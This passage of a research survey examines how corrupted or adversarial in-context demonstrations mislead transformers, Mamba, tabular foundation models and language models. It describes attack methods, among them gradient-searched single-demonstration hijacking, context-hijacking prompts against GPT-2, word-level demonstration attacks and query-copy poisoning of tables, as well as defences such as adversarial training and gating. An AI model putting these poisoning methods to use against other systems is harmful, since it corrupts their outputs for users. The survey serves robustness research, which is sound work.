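At every depth tested, attacks using the formulas from Theorem 4.1 raised these models' ground-truth error (the squared distance between the prediction and the true value). The targeted error (the squared distance between the prediction and the attacker's chosen value) stayed large, so the attacks did not give the attacker control over the models. On one-layer linear transformers, the same attacks brought the targeted error close to zero.

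Anwar and colleagues then searched directly for attacks using gradient descent. They picked demonstrations at random, set the entries under attack to zero, and adjusted them over 100 steps to bring the model's output closer to a target. In the main experiments, the target was the value that a task vector perpendicular to the true one would give. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts and three separately trained models.

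Changing the input of a single demonstration was enough to make the targeted error very small. Joint-attacks, which change both the input and the label, did slightly better, most noticeably when they altered only one demonstration. Label-attacks generally had to alter several demonstrations to achieve a low targeted error.

The linear model offers a likely reason for this difference. With 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations, its fully trained W is 40/61 times the identity matrix, and a typical label has a size of about 4.5. To move the prediction by 4.5, an attacker who alters only one label must change it by about 61, or nearly 14 times the typical size. An attacker who keeps a typical label and chooses the input needs an input only about three times the usual length, because it can point in the same direction as the query, whereas a random input in 20 dimensions overlaps little with the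 query.

Single-label attacks on the GPT-2-style models may exist even though they are hard to find. Anwar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they ran a gradient search against ordinary least squares. Its prediction is linear in the labels, so an exact single-label attack exists whenever the label's coefficient is not zero. The search failed there because its budget was limited, and the same could be true for the transformers. The successful feature-attacks are stronger evidence because each one is an example of a hijacked prediction.

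Longer prompts improved robustness when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but robustness was about the same at every length when the proportion was fixed. The limit on bounded changes would predict this pattern, although the attacks had no explicit bound and were restricted only by the search. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness in models with 2 to 16 layers.

### Training on altered prompts

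Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Anwar and colleagues generated a new attack for each training prompt, altering either one or three demonstrations. They trained some models this way from scratch for 500,000 steps, and gave others 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 adversarial steps. The two schedules gave similar robustness, so adversarial fine-tuning was enough and took much less compute than adversarial training from scratch.

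Robustness improved most against the type of attack used in training, especially for feature-attacks. Training against feature-attacks also helped a great deal against joint-attacks, as expected, since a feature-attack can change 20 of the 21 numbers that a joint-attack can. It helped modestly against label-attacks, and training on altered labels helped modestly against feature-attacks and joint-attacks.

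Models trained with three altered demonstrations could also be robust to attacks that altered seven, or 17.5% of the prompt, particularly when the training attacks changed inputs. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training on label attacks and very little after the other two kinds of training.

A model that can learn to resist seven altered demonstrations is not inherently vulnerable to one. However, the training attacks used only five gradient steps and the test attacks used 100, so a longer or different search might still succeed. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* notes that stronger attacks have defeated many earlier defences, though it counts adversarial training among the most reliable. Anwar and colleagues themselves advise caution because linear regression is a simple task.

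Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, analyze adversarial training theoretically for the one-layer linear model. Their attacker adds demonstrations to the end of a clean prompt and can move each added input by at most a fixed distance, without changing its label. They prove an upper bound on the squared error under attack. Training with about √M added demonstrations is enough to keep that bound at the same order of magnitude when the attacker adds M. If the attacker adds 100, for example, training with a number on the order of ten is enough.

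This result describes how the damage grows, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions. With unit-variance inputs in d dimensions, the bound is never below 2d. A model that always outputs zero has an error of only d/2 on the same scale, and no attack on the prompt can change that error.

Their formula for the trained weights also shows how a linear model becomes robust. With 40 clean demonstrations, three altered ones, 20 dimensions and a movement limit of √20, adversarial training shrinks W from 0.67 to 0.29 times the identity. This weakens the effect of both the attack and the clean demonstrations. Shrinking W can reduce the worst error in regression, but it would not help in classification, where only the sign of the score matters. A linear classifier benefits only if adversarial training also changes the direction of W, which requires inputs that vary more in some directions than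 in others.

### Transfer between models

An attack transfers if an altered prompt built for one model makes another model output the same target. Anwar and colleagues tested this between GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting weights. Feature-attacks on three demonstrations transferred well between models with three or six layers, and progressively worse between larger ones. Attacks also transferred fairly well between small and medium models of different depths, but the largest models shared few weaknesses with the others.

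They also compared transformers with ordinary least squares, which earlier researchers had suggested such models learn to implement. On prompts altered to attack least squares, some transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares, but others did not. Prompts altered to attack transformers produced much larger disagreements, which grew as the target moved further from the true value. If the transformers had been running least squares, both methods should have responded to an altered prompt in the same way.

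These results limit how far the linear theorem applies to larger models. The GPT-2-style transformers are vulnerable to a single altered input, but apparently not because they compute the linear transformer's weighted sum. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models trained in the same way may even learn different algorithms from one another, but acknowledge that transfer tests cannot show what those algorithms are. Because attacks transfer poorly, a precise attack on a large model probably requires access to that model. Poor transfer protects less against an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, since the formulas from Theorem 4.1 raised the ground-truth error of GPT-2-style models even when the predictions missed the attacker's target.

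### From regression to classification

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies misleading demonstrations with labels of ±1. The attacker copies the query, moves the copy onto the boundary between the two classes and gives it the label opposite to the query's. This demonstration closely resembles the query, and its label counts as correct because a point on the boundary could belong to either class. The test prompt contains only repeats of this demonstration, which compete with the model's prior. The prior here is a typical task direction learned in pretraining.

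If the pretraining prompts had n demonstrations in d dimensions, up to about n/d^(3/2) copies of a misleading demonstration barely raise the error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theory also assumes that n is at least about d², which makes this number at least √d, so a single misleading demonstration never matters much in this model. Each copy shifts the score by order d/n, which matches the limit on bounded changes for inputs of length √d. With enough copies, accuracy in the experiments fell to 50%, the level of random guessing.

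Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that deeper models were more robust, both in their theory and in experiments with linear transformers. Anwar and colleagues saw no such benefit, but they searched for attacks tailored to each model, and such a search can adapt to a deeper network. A misleading demonstration built only from the query stays the same at every depth.

Whether an attack on regression also works on classification therefore depends on what the attacker can change. The single-label attack does not carry over to a linear classifier with bounded inputs and many demonstrations, because a label of ±1 cannot compensate for a demonstration's small weight. Changing a single input still works if inputs are unbounded. If they are bounded, one alteration may fail, but a few can be enough.

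### From toy models to language models

Large language models can also perform regression from a prompt. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 numerical examples and found that their predictions rivalled those of standard methods such as random forests. Language models can therefore do the task that Anwar and colleagues chose, but they may not use the same algorithm or share its weaknesses. Attacks transferred poorly even between the larger GPT-2-style transformers, which had trained on identical tasks.

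Fu and colleagues object that Anwar and colleagues let the attacker move an input anywhere in a continuous space, while a real prompt consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, swapping one token for another moves that vector a distance of exactly √2, so an attacker cannot use the unlimited inputs in Theorem 4.1. However, a limited change in the text can still cause a large change in attention after several layers.

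Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example with GPT-2, which correctly completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats the true statement that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, the answer can change to "basketball". The answer changed after two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version. These models differ in width as well as depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of extra layers.

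In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made small changes to the wording of demonstrations in classification prompts, without changing the labels or the query. They tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B. With LLaMA-7B on a topic-classification dataset, the attack turned 59% of the correct answers into wrong ones when the prompt had one demonstration and 98% when it had eight.

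These experiments confirm that altered inputs can mislead a language model even when every label is untouched. They don't test whether one altered demonstration can outweigh many clean ones, because the one-demonstration prompts had no other demonstrations and the attacker could alter every demonstration in the longer prompts. This freedom to alter every demonstration also explains how a longer prompt could make the attack more successful, while a longer prompt helped the model in the regression experiments when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed.

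## The case that training teaches a model to ignore corrupted demonstrations

A vote fails once corrupted demonstrations hold most of the weight. A model that could recognise these demonstrations and reduce their weight would not have this limit. Li, Lu and colleagues proved that training can teach Mamba, a sequence model that competes with transformers, to do this if the corrupted demonstrations contain a mark similar to those in the training prompts. When wrong labels have no mark, training helps much less, and one half remains a limit for any model that does not know how common the errors are.

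### Linear attention with a gate

Mamba reads a prompt one column at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. At each column, a learned gate sets how much of the old state the new column replaces. In the one-layer version that Li, Lu and colleagues analyse, the final score is

F = Σ Gᵢ · yᵢ · pᵢᵀWp,

where pᵢ is the column of demonstration i, p is the query's column, W comes from training and Gᵢ is the weight from the gate. Setting every Gᵢ to 1 turns this into linear attention, so the two models differ only in the gate. Its weight is

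Gᵢ = σ(w·pᵢ) × Π (1 − σ(w·pⱼ)), with the product running over all columns j after i.

Here w is a trained vector, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is the weight with which demonstration i enters the state. The product is the fraction of that weight left after the later columns, so it also favors demonstrations near the query.

Suppose that a prompt has one clean demonstration with the right label, followed by three marked ones with the wrong label. All four match the query equally well. Without a gate, the score in favour of the right answer is 1 − 3 = −2, so the prediction is wrong. Now let σ be 0.4 for the clean demonstration and 0.01 for the marked ones. The clean demonstration has weight 0.4 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.39, and the other three together have 0.03. The score is +0.36, and the prediction is right even though 75% of the prompt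 is corrupted. (The query's own column shrinks all four weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the sign.)

### Relevant patterns, irrelevant patterns and marks

In the data model behind the proof, a marked input is

x = μ + κν + κₐv,

where μ is one of M₁ relevant patterns, ν is an irrelevant pattern, v is one of V marks, κ is a small random number and κₐ is the size of the mark. The patterns and marks are all at right angles to one another. Each training prompt has l_tr demonstrations, and each demonstration contains a random mark with probability pₐ. The label of a marked demonstration is a coin toss, whereas an unmarked one always has the right label.

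A task assigns +1 to one relevant pattern and −1 to another. The training tasks must give every pattern both labels equally often. With six patterns, Li, Lu and colleagues can arrange them in a ring and have each task give two neighbours opposite labels. Six training tasks are then enough for the theorems to cover all 30 possible tasks.

The right angles make the problem easier than it would be with real text. The phrase "James Bond" may carry information about a film's genre, or even its quality, and a gate that reacts to it could then also react to clean reviews. To support their data model, Li, Lu and colleagues reduced the sentence vectors of SST-2 reviews from 768 components to the ten most important. A classifier still reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% on the full vectors. This suggests that a few directions hold most of the sentiment, but it does not test whether an inserted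 phrase is separate from them.

### How training closes the gate

By Theorem 1, training reduces the expected hinge loss on such prompts to ε, given large enough batches, enough steps and suitable limits on mark size and prompt length. The gate learns to ignore marked demonstrations because their coin-toss labels contain no information about the right answer. Any weight on them adds noise and takes weight away from clean demonstrations, so gradient descent turns w against every mark.

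By the end of training, the gate input w·pᵢ is at most of order −log M₁ for a marked demonstration and stays above a constant for a clean one. The sigmoid of a large negative number x is close to eˣ, so the weight of a marked demonstration falls like a power of 1/M₁. With six patterns, for example, a gate input of −3 log 6 would give a gate value of about 0.5%.

Theorem 2 covers new prompts of l_ts demonstrations, in which a share α contains marks and the labels of marked demonstrations can follow any rule. The zero-one error is at most ε if

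α < min(1, pₐ·l_tr/l_ts)

and the marks and the prompt length meet these conditions:

| Property | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the mark | a combination of training marks whose coefficients have a positive sum, plus any component unrelated to the patterns | the gate reacts to it |
| Size of the mark | at least the training size, and below an upper limit | a small mark might not close the gate, and a huge one would disturb attention |
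| Minimum prompt length | of order log M₁/(1 − α) | enough clean demonstrations remain |
| Maximum prompt length | a power of M₁, divided by α | the leftover weights of marked demonstrations stay small in total |

The direction condition follows from how the gate works. All training marks are equally common, so w should end up with roughly the same negative product, −c, with each. A new mark with coefficients λ₁, λ₂, … then contributes −c(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) to the gate's input. A positive sum pushes the gate towards closing, a zero sum has no effect, and a negative sum opens the gate wider than it would be for a clean demonstration. An attacker who knows the training marks could therefore choose a new mark with a negative sum to make corruption more influential.

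Multiplying both sides of the limit on α by l_ts shows that a test prompt must contain fewer marked demonstrations, on average, than a training prompt. If training prompts have 40 demonstrations and half are marked, the theorem covers α up to 0.5 in a test prompt of 40 demonstrations, up to 0.8 in a prompt of 25, and any α below 1 in a prompt of 20 or fewer.

The minimum length still applies, so handling 99% corruption, where only one demonstration in a hundred is clean, takes a prompt with on the order of 100·log M₁ demonstrations. The training prompts must contain at least as many marked demonstrations as that test prompt. When α is near one half, however, the gate greatly reduces the required length. At α = 0.49, its length factor 1/(1 − α) is about 2, compared with 4,900 in the corresponding theorem for linear transformers.

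### The cost of learning a gate

Mamba needs larger training batches than the linear transformer when marks are numerous or faint. Its required batch size contains an extra term of order V²/(β⁴κₐ²(1 − pₐ)²), where β is the length of the pattern vectors. Doubling the number of different marks (V) or halving their size (κₐ) makes this term four times as large. When 60% of the training demonstrations have marks (pₐ = 0.6), the factor 1/(1 − pₐ)² is 6.25.

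Mamba also needs more training steps than the linear transformer, by a factor of order l_tr, the number of demonstrations in a training prompt. With 20 demonstrations, that means 20 times as many steps, up to a constant. Much of this difference may come from the scale of the output. Mamba's gate weights sum to less than one, whereas the linear transformer sums its terms without dividing by their number, so its score and gradients grow with the prompt. Dividing by the number of demonstrations would probably remove most of the linear transformer's advantage.

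Training marks must also be at least of order V/β⁴ in size, because a gate can't learn to respond to a mark it can barely detect. The linear transformer has no such minimum because it doesn't rely on detecting the marks.

### Tests with up to 80% marked demonstrations

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested a one-layer Mamba model on the synthetic tests in which the linear transformer failed above α = 1/2. Mamba's error stayed below 0.01 until α was close to 0.8 under all three labelling rules. The prompts had 20 demonstrations and six relevant patterns, with pₐ = 0.6. The test marks were new combinations of three training marks, with coefficient sums of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3.

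Since training and test prompts had the same length, Theorem 2 covers only α below 0.6 here. The model did better than the theorem guarantees, which is unsurprising. The proof uses the condition on α to ensure that marked demonstrations have no more leftover influence at test time than in training, but sixteen marked demonstrations instead of twelve do little harm if each has almost no weight.

The low error is also surprising because, at α = 0.8, about 12% of such prompts should contain no clean demonstration that matches the query. A model that used only matching demonstrations would have no reliable label to use in those prompts. Mamba probably also uses clean demonstrations of the other class, since a complaint labeled "negative" implies that praise should be "positive". The proof allows for this, because training gives a negative attention score to two patterns that oppose each other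 in a training task. Only about 1% of the prompts should have no clean demonstration of either class.

The theorems compare only sufficient conditions, so they do not prove that a linear transformer must fail when the corruption rate is above one half. The vote argument shows that the trained linear transformer does fail above that rate when the corrupted labels are flipped, but not when they are random.

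*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that a transformer with standard pretraining cannot reach optimal robustness, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, whereas a deep enough one with adversarial pretraining can approach it. However, the theory assumes clean demonstrations, so it does not establish how a model should treat corrupted ones.

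A transformer can also learn to ignore marks without Mamba's gate. In additional experiments, Li, Lu and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. With marked demonstrations at random positions, their accuracy was as follows:

| α | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| 0.6 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 98.0% | 81.0% |
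| 0.8 | 95.6% | 67.8% |

At α = 0.5, three-layer Mamba reached 99.7%, barely more than the softmax transformer. Extra heads did not give linear attention a comparable improvement.

Softmax may work so well because it lets a mark shrink the weights of all marked demonstrations together. Suppose that a matching demonstration has attention score s, any other has score 0, and a mark adds m to either. In one layer of linear attention, a marked demonstration has weight s + m if it matches and m if it doesn't, and these cannot both be zero. Setting m = −s removes the marked matches but gives the other marked demonstrations a weight of −s. In softmax attention, the weights before normalisation are e^(s+m) and e^m, so the mark multiplies both by e^m, which is about 0.7% when m = −5. Softmax can therefore replace the gate, provided that training makes m negative.

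The advantage was smaller on real text. When three quarters of the reviews in an SST-2 prompt contained the inserted phrase, at random positions, Mamba reached 73.9% and the linear transformer 70.0%.

### Why one half is the limit without a mark

Now suppose there are no marks and each label is flipped independently with probability α. Let f be a task that assigns +1 or −1 to every input, and let −f be the task that assigns the opposite labels.

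1. Under task f with flip rate α, the label of demonstration i equals f(xᵢ) with probability 1 − α.
2. Under task −f with flip rate 1 − α, the correct label is −f(xᵢ). A flip turns it into f(xᵢ), which again happens with probability 1 − α.
3. Both cases therefore produce exactly the same prompts with the same probabilities, and any model gives the same answers in both.
4. The right answers are opposite. If the model's error is e in the first case, it is 1 − e in the second, so at least one of the two errors is one half or more.

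Suppose 70% of the favourable reviews in a prompt have the label "negative" and 70% of the unfavourable ones have the label "positive". This could be ordinary sentiment classification with 70% wrong labels, or a task with reversed labels and 30% wrong ones. The prompt alone doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two, whatever the model's architecture or training method.

A model can avoid this difficulty if it uses the correct flip rate, α. At α = 0.7, it can take a vote and give the opposite answer. This works as well as an ordinary vote at α = 0.3, and by Hoeffding's bound 58 equally weighted votes are enough in either case for an error of at most 1%. The labels contain no information only when α is exactly one half. The model therefore needs only to distinguish α above one half from α below it, and assuming that it is below amounts to trusting the majority.

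Researchers had made this assumption long before in-context learning. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) traces it to Angluin and Laird, who restricted the noise rate to less than one half in 1988. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that flips scale a classifier based on a simple average by 1 − 2α, the same factor as in Frei and Vardi's model. Above one half the factor is negative, which reverses every prediction. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the general formula. If η is the probability that a clean label is positive, the probability after flipping is

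(1 − 2α)η + α.

Replacing η with 1 − η and α with 1 − α gives the same number, which reflects the symmetry between a task and its opposite.

This argument applies only to two classes. With c classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, voting works at noise rates below (c − 1)/c. Even above that rate, a model can sometimes find the right label by using the fact that the errors are evenly spread. With three classes and 90% noise, for example, the right label appears 10% of the time and each wrong label 45%, so the right label can be identified as the odd one out, which is impossible with two classes.

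The argument also assumes that training favors neither f nor −f. This holds for the training data of Li, Lu and colleagues, in which every relevant pattern takes both labels equally often.

### What a mark adds

A mark divides the demonstrations in the prompt into two groups, and training determines which group the model uses. If an attacker flipped every unmarked label and left the marked ones correct, the trained gate would discard the correct demonstrations and keep the corrupted ones. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming that unmarked labels are always correct.

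When a prompt contains both kinds of corruption, the gate can remove only the marked kind. If 60 of 100 demonstrations are marked and 12 of the other 40 have flipped labels, 30% of the labels are wrong after the gate removes the marked demonstrations, and the model again predicts by a vote over those that remain. The gate also gives more weight to demonstrations near the query, so only a few of them decide the vote, and unmarked flips can do more damage than they would in an evenly weighted vote.

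Robust statistics has a close parallel. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), the highest possible breakdown point is one half for equivariant estimators, whose results shift and stretch along with the data. But *Breakdown and groups* describes a plausible case in which an estimator could recover the signal from data that are 99% noise, because the few good points lie very close to a straight line. Like a mark, the line can be used to tell good data from bad.

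### Training on unmarked noise

Training on unmarked noise can still help when the noise is moderate. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional linear regression, with Gaussian noise added to the labels in the training prompts. When the noise in the test prompts had a standard deviation above 0.5, models trained with substantial noise did clearly better than models trained with little or none. With less test noise, noisy training had almost no effect on the accuracy of the two larger model sizes, but it made the smallest, with three layers, noticeably less accurate.

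Every label in these prompts is slightly wrong, so the model has no corrupted minority to ignore. Training on them probably helps by teaching the model how much to trust labels in general. For Gaussian noise of known size, the best predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks its estimate more when the noise is larger. Training at a given noise level can teach a model the right amount of shrinkage. The noise was also mild. Clean labels in this setting have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so even the strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 1, adds only 5% to their variance.

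For classification, Chandrupatla and colleagues trained Frei and Vardi's linear classifier on prompts with up to 40% flipped labels. The classifier still learned to handle clean queries. At 40%, its accuracy on the training batches never reached 100%. This is expected, because a majority of the 20 labels will often be wrong by chance. As in Lutz and colleagues' noisy-label experiment, training on noise seems to preserve the vote among labels rather than teach the model to find the wrong ones.

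### A single wrong copy among thousands of rows

Tabular foundation models apply in-context learning to tables. The labelled rows are the demonstrations, and the model predicts the label of a new row without further training. Developers pretrain these models mostly on synthetic tables, and the models tolerate random label errors well. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested a 12-layer version of one such model, TabPFN, on a table of 6,000 rows with up to 35% of the labels flipped. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, remained high. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that another such model tends to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods when random labels replace up to half of the originals. In a balanced two-class table, replacing half makes about a quarter of the labels wrong.

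Neither test shows that the models recognise wrong labels, because a vote among thousands of rows would also tolerate these error rates. A different attack suggests that the models rely on something similar to a vote. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) replaced one random row of each table (at most 2,400 rows) with an exact copy of the query that had the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, this row reversed an average of 53% of TabICLv2's previously correct predictions and 65% of a newer TabPFN's. Three such copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label changed almost nothing, so the wrong label caused the reversals.

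A copy of the query is normally the best evidence in a table, and pretraining on ordinary data does not teach a model to discount it. Alparslan describes the models as drawing sound conclusions "from forged evidence". The weakness also appears outside in-context learning. A random forest trained on the same tables almost always gave the wrong answer too, while logistic regression rarely did.

A model can easily detect an exact copy of the query by comparing the query with every row. It could in principle learn to treat a match as a sign of corruption, but it would then also discard correctly labeled duplicates. Whether the model can identify corrupted rows therefore depends on its training data as well as on the type of corruption.

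### Training against an attacker

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer against attackers that learned at the same time. Their model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), chooses actions based on the actions and rewards recorded in its context. In the main test, it chose among five options 500 times, and the attacker could change the reward it saw for 40% of those choices. The test measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

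The table shows the average regret under attacks trained against the robust models. An adaptive attacker can react to the model's earlier choices, while a fixed attacker always shifts an option's rewards by the same amount. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for this problem.

| Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT without adversarial training | 61.6 | 97.9 | 37.3 | 12.1 |
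| DPT trained against fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 21.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 34.1 | 9.1 |

Training against fixed attackers cut the regret under a fixed attack by almost two thirds, with little loss of performance when there was no attack. But it barely helped against an adaptive attacker, and neither kind of adversarial training helped against random shifts. The models seem to have learned to correct for the attacks used in training, much as the gate closes only on marks seen in training.

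The model may also have been able to detect the false rewards by their size. True average rewards lay between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The attacker's budget allowed shifts of about 1.3 for every option at once, more than four standard deviations of the noise, so many false rewards must have looked implausible. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly explain that the model has learned which tasks are likely and can discount corruption that does not fit them. They add that standard guarantees would apply only if the true average rewards remain identifiable from the corrupted data. Two-class labels with an unknown flip rate fail this condition, because a wrong label looks exactly like a right one.

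Language models can also learn to resist wrong answers in their context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the user suggests a wrong solution or the model's own earlier replies contain one. Such prompts lowered the performance of models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. They then trained small open models by reinforcement learning on questions with automatically checkable answers, inserting synthetic mistakes into the context. When the context contained a wrong answer, these models did 43–60% better than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes.

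The mistakes in these prompts concern the question the model must answer, so they resemble Alparslan's copies of the query more than scattered wrong labels. This kind of training may teach a model to check a suggestion against its own reasoning, or to reject suggestions because they are usually wrong. The second strategy is equivalent to inverting a vote when α is known to exceed one half, and it would cause errors with a user whose suggestions are usually right.

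## The case that prior knowledge decides how much wrong labels matter

A model that knows a task only from its prompt cannot tell 70% wrong labels from a reversed task with 30% wrong labels. But a pretrained language model can usually classify "The cast is wonderful" as positive without any demonstrations, so wrong labels have to overcome what it would predict anyway. This prior knowledge helps explain why random labels sometimes do little harm, and why the harm varies so much between tasks and models.

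### Random labels and the dispute of 2022

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models). Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. In the main experiment, they replaced every label with a random choice from the possible answers, which makes about half the labels wrong in a two-class task. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

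Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but kept 97% of the gain that demonstrations normally bring in multiple choice. Other changes often lowered scores more. Several models scored 3–16 points lower when unrelated text replaced the demonstrations' inputs, and models that predict the label directly scored 5–16 points lower when the labels were random English words. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

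Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that these averages hid large differences between datasets. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted the line

accuracy = β₀ + β₁(1 − α).

The slope β₁ was about 0.31 in their setup, so going from all labels correct to all labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 31 points on average. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest slope was on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between the two extremes. The slope is only a rough summary, because different patterns of decline could give the same fitted line. If predictions followed a vote among the demonstration labels, for example, accuracy would stay almost flat until α approached one half and then drop sharply, but the fitted line could look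 the same as for a steady decline.

Some of the hate-speech gap probably comes from label frequency. When one label is rare, flipping every label makes the rare one common in the prompt, which can sway a model regardless of the inputs. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope fell but was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 0.31 for GPT-J.

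The prompting method also affects how much wrong labels matter. Half of Min and colleagues' configurations used channel prompting, which picks the label that makes the input text most probable. Yoo and colleagues found that channel prompting, detailed task descriptions and correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels all reduce sensitivity to wrong labels, while more demonstrations increase it. They also found that low sensitivity can be a sign of failure, because the models struggled on the datasets with slopes below 0.1 even when the labels were correct.

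Accuracy can also miss the damage, because a model that lowers its probability for the right answer from 99% to 60% still gets the answer right. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore also measured probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. For LLaMa-2-70B on the film reviews of SST-2, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the right answer by 0.51, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by 0.6. This model did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, so a test with only 16 would have understated it.

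How demonstrations are selected also matters. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* drew them at random. When *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) instead chose those most similar to the query, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost every dataset. We would expect this from attention, which gives similar demonstrations more weight.

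### Following the labels or recovering the truth

Suppose every label in a sentiment prompt is reversed and the query is a favourable review. The model should answer "negative" if the user deliberately redefined the labels, but "positive" if the labels are mistakes. Studies of flipped labels use both standards, often for the same kind of prompt. A model that follows the reversed rule perfectly scores 0% when the original label counts as correct and 100% when the reversed label does.

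Random labels contain no rule to follow, so Min and colleagues' main test could not show whether a model can learn a new one.

Kossen and colleagues tested directly whether models can learn new rules, counting the flipped label as correct. Large models such as Falcon-40B and LLaMa-2-70B did better than guessing, so they had learned the reversed rule to some extent. But they were less certain than with ordinary labels, and their confidence levelled off as the prompt grew. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped only at first.

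The same experiment included the arbitrary labels A and B. The models learned "A means negative" as easily as "A means positive". They learned both more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. The sentences and the task were the same in each case, so the difference in speed must come from the meanings the models already associated with the label words.

### Where wrong labels take effect

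Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how wrong labels change the computation inside a model. They counted the original label as correct. In their main condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so if one sports article was labelled "business", all of them were. They tested eleven models on 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt.

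At 40 demonstrations, these permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points compared with correct labels. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and permuting only half the labels lowered it by 12. In tasks with more than two classes, the model's rate of choosing the permuted label doubled over the 40 demonstrations, so it was at least partly learning the wrong rule, not just making more random errors.

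Halawi and colleagues tracked how predictions form using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. Accuracy was similar for correct and permuted labels in the early layers and then diverged. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy improved with correct labels and declined with permuted ones.

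They then disabled parts of the network after a chosen late layer. The table shows the average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted, late attention disabled | Permuted, late layers disabled | Correct labels, full model | Correct, late layers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
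| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Stopping early could protect GPT-J, which regains about ten points, but the change for GPT-NeoX is smaller than the standard error of 1.5 points. In GPT-J, disabling late attention works as well as disabling whole layers, which suggests that attention brings in the wrong labels.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to individual attention heads. Some heads in late layers attend from the query to the labels of demonstrations in the same class and make those labels more probable. Using a toy dataset in which, for example, vegetables had the label "sport", the researchers found five such heads in GPT-J. Disabling the five closed 39% of the gap between correct and permuted labels across the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the labels were correct. Disabling five randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues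 call the label-copying heads "false induction heads", but they act much like a vote among matching demonstrations, and the copying is harmful only because the labels are wrong.

Liu found a similar sequence in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, with eight identical wrong labels. The logit lens gave the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11 of 16, but accuracy fell to zero by layer 14. In another small model, Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention activations at three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels. This raised the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the prompt with correct labels.

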